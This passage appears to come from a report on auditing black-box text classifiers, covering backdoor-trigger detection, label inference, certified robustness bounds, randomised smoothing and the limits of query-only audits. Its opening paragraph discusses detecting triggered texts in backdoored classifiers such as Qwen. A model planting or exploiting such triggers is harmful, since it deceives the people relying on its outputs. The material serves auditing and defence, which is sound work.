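The method is more useful to a deployer screening incoming texts than to an analyst testing a classifier before purchase. It judges one text at a time, and Liu and Zou supplied the triggered texts themselves. An analyst who doesn't know the trigger has no suspicious texts to submit. The method also needs explanations from the classifier, which an ordinary fine-tuned BERT doesn't give. BBCaL, a rival method that needs only labels, missed at least 98.7% of triggered texts on Qwen. Many of its scores were tied, so at the chosen threshold it flagged almost no texts, clean or triggered.

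### Causes, labels and training data

Queries can show that a word causes errors, but not why the classifier responds to it that way. If the classifier calls "One of the better movies she has delivered" negative, the analyst can put "better" into 200 other positive reviews and count how many change to negative. Frequent changes would show that the word itself causes errors. The reason might be that many training reviews said a film "could have been better", or that the vendor added a clumsy rule.

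A buyer often doesn't need to know why a classifier fails. The developer does need to know in order to fix the fault because, as Casper and colleagues warn, training on the failed examples may leave the underlying problem in place.

Du and colleagues try to find out what a label means in practice when an endpoint returns only the label. In their method, Label Forensics, a language model writes sentences around words from the lexical database WordNet, and the classifier labels them. For each label, the software selects sentences that keep the label when paraphrased and differ from sentences given other labels. A language model then proposes short descriptions of the label, and another model checks how many of the selected sentences support each description.

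Across five classifiers, new sentences generated from the recovered regions got the expected label 92.24% of the time on average, and between 82% and 100% for individual labels. This measures how consistently the classifier treats similar sentences, not whether the descriptions of its labels are right. The quality of those descriptions varied a lot. An emotion classifier's label for joy was described as "joy, cheerfulness", but a spam filter's label for legitimate mail was described as "brightness, cleanliness". A label for prompts that try to get around a chatbot's safeguards was described as "fulfillment, prerequisites", which would mislead most readers.

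Du and colleagues also examined an undocumented Hugging Face classifier and concluded that its labels 0 and 1 meant negative and positive sentiment. The sample sentences make this plausible. The numerical match is less convincing, because label 0's similarity to "very negative" in a known sentiment classifier was 0.36, only slightly higher than its 0.31 similarity to legitimate mail in a spam filter. Label Forensics could still alert a buyer to a "spam" filter that really reacts to angry messages, but it would not show whether the developer intended that.

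In the Workado case, any customer could have discovered the detector's poor results on non-academic writing by sending it some. Queries could at best have given customers reason to suspect that Workado's account of the training data was wrong, whereas the students' own documentation confirmed that it was.

### Tests and guarantees

Casper and colleagues say that a finite number of queries cannot generally guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. A small exception is the film sentence from the start, which has only eight versions. If the classifier labels all eight correctly and always gives the same text the same label, the analyst can prove it robust at that sentence with eight calls.

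Longer reviews have too many versions to test every one. If 300 randomly chosen versions of a review all get the right label, the analyst can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its versions fail. If the review has $10^{31}$ versions, almost $10^{29}$ could still fail.

A certified bound covers every allowed version at once. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, use the weights to calculate how far each of a network's outputs can move when the words change:

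$$|F_i(x')-F_i(x)| \le \sum_j M_{ij}|\delta_j| + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j,k}T_{ijk}|\delta_j||\delta_k|.$$

Here $F_i$ is an output, $\delta$ is the change in the word vectors, $M$ limits how steeply the output can change, and $T$ limits how quickly that steepness can change.

Suppose the film sentence has logits of 2 for positive and −1 for negative, and a bound of this kind shows that any allowed swap changes the positive logit by at most 1.2 and the negative logit by at most 0.9. In the worst case the logits are 0.8 and −0.1, so the label stays positive for every allowed version, including those nobody has tried. If the limits were 1.8 and 1.5 instead, the worst case would be 0.2 against 0.5 and the proof would fail. The classifier might still be robust, since the bound can overestimate the possible change.

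A proof of robustness applies only to the texts and changes it covers, so a proof for synonym swaps does not establish robustness to typing errors. Bouri and colleagues derive bounds for two older kinds of network, LSTMs and CNNs, and their method does not yet handle deleted words.

Claims of "certified" robustness also need checking. The introduction to *S-GBT* reports 90.7% "certified robust accuracy" on questions from Yahoo, but nobody proved robustness for each text. The figure comes from running an attack on 1,000 texts that the classifier had already labelled correctly. The classifier's clean accuracy was 63.3%, so it withstood the attack on only about 57% of all texts.

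Randomised smoothing can provide a robustness guarantee without access to the weights, but only for a modified classifier. In one version, the analyst might take a 100-word review, blank out all but ten randomly chosen words, send the result to the endpoint and record the label. After 1,000 such calls, each with a new random choice of words, the most common label becomes the answer of this "smoothed" classifier.

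Suppose an attacker replaces three of the 100 words. Whenever the ten visible words include none of the three, the endpoint receives exactly the same text as before. The chance that they include at least one is

$$1-\frac{90 \times 89 \times 88}{100 \times 99 \times 98} \approx 27.3\%,$$

so the attacker can reduce the share of positive answers by at most 27.3 percentage points. If 850 of the 1,000 calls returned "positive", the true share is at least about 83% with 95% confidence. It therefore stays above 55% under any three replacements, and "positive" keeps its majority.

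This guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, so the cinema chain would have to make 1,000 calls for every review it sorts. It also holds only if the model behind the endpoint doesn't change. A classifier that wasn't trained on mostly blank texts may not produce a large enough majority to certify anything. The guarantee also covers any three replacements, including swapping "best" for "worst", where the label may need to change.

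### The case for testing from outside

Cen and Alur (*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, 2024) argue that query access is the minimum any audit needs. Two models can share their training data, training procedure or architecture and still behave differently, so an auditor cannot predict how a finished model will behave from any one of these alone. They compare black-box testing to crash-testing a car, which shows what happens in a collision even if nobody inspects the parts.

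Query access also requires less of the vendor, because it does not expose trade secrets or customers' data. It covers the whole service that people use, including the threshold and any filter, whereas an analyst with only the weights may be testing one component. It does not depend on how the classifier works, so an analyst can send the same texts to ten vendors with different architectures, and another group can repeat the test.

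Cen and Alur go too far when they say that black-box results are guaranteed to match behaviour in practice. A vendor can replace the model or treat a tester's account differently, and Cen and Alur list protection against manipulation as future work. They also accept that black-box audits cannot show what a developer intended or whether it followed good practice. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since both support giving auditors more than query access when the question requires it.

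Cen and Alur point out that a vendor gains by revealing as little as possible if its claim about a classifier is presumed true until an auditor disproves it, but has a reason to provide more access if it must prove the claim itself. The film-review test put robust accuracy between 66.4% and 75.2%, against a claimed 70%. That claim would stand if the auditor had to disprove it, but the vendor would need more evidence if it had to prove it.

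### Testing inside the developer's environment

Some arrangements let auditors use gradients without taking a copy of the weights. Casper and colleagues describe a remote interface through which auditors run their own programs on a model that stays on the developer's servers. In another arrangement, auditors develop their tests on a mock model and the developer runs them on the real one. Auditors could also work in a secure room at the developer's offices, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to nuclear sites.

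All of these arrangements make the analyst less independent. The analyst depends on the developer's machines and on its assurance that the model being tested is the one it sells. The developer may be able to see the attack code and the test texts, and a confidentiality agreement may give it some control over what the analyst can publish. Outsiders cannot repeat the test unless they get the same access.

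Some restrictions are reasonable, because certain internal measurements would let someone reconstruct the weights. Casper and colleagues suggest a process for settling disputes over requests for such measurements, so that the developer doesn't decide alone.

The analyst can recover much of the lost independence by taking the altered texts out of the room. Suppose a gradient search finds failing versions of 30 of the 228 reviews that survived the query search. The analyst sends them to the public endpoint from an ordinary account, and 27 fail there too. If the judges accept all 27, anyone can check those failures without trusting the developer's environment, and robust accuracy falls from 71.0% to

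$$\frac{284-27}{400} \approx 64.3\%.$$

The three texts that fail only inside the room suggest that the developer's copy may differ from the product. The vendor's claim of 70% covers only searches of up to 500 calls, so the lower figure would not refute it, but it would show how much that limit leaves out. If the gradient search had found nothing, the analyst would have no texts to test outside the room, and readers would have to trust that the developer had supplied the right model and allowed a proper search.
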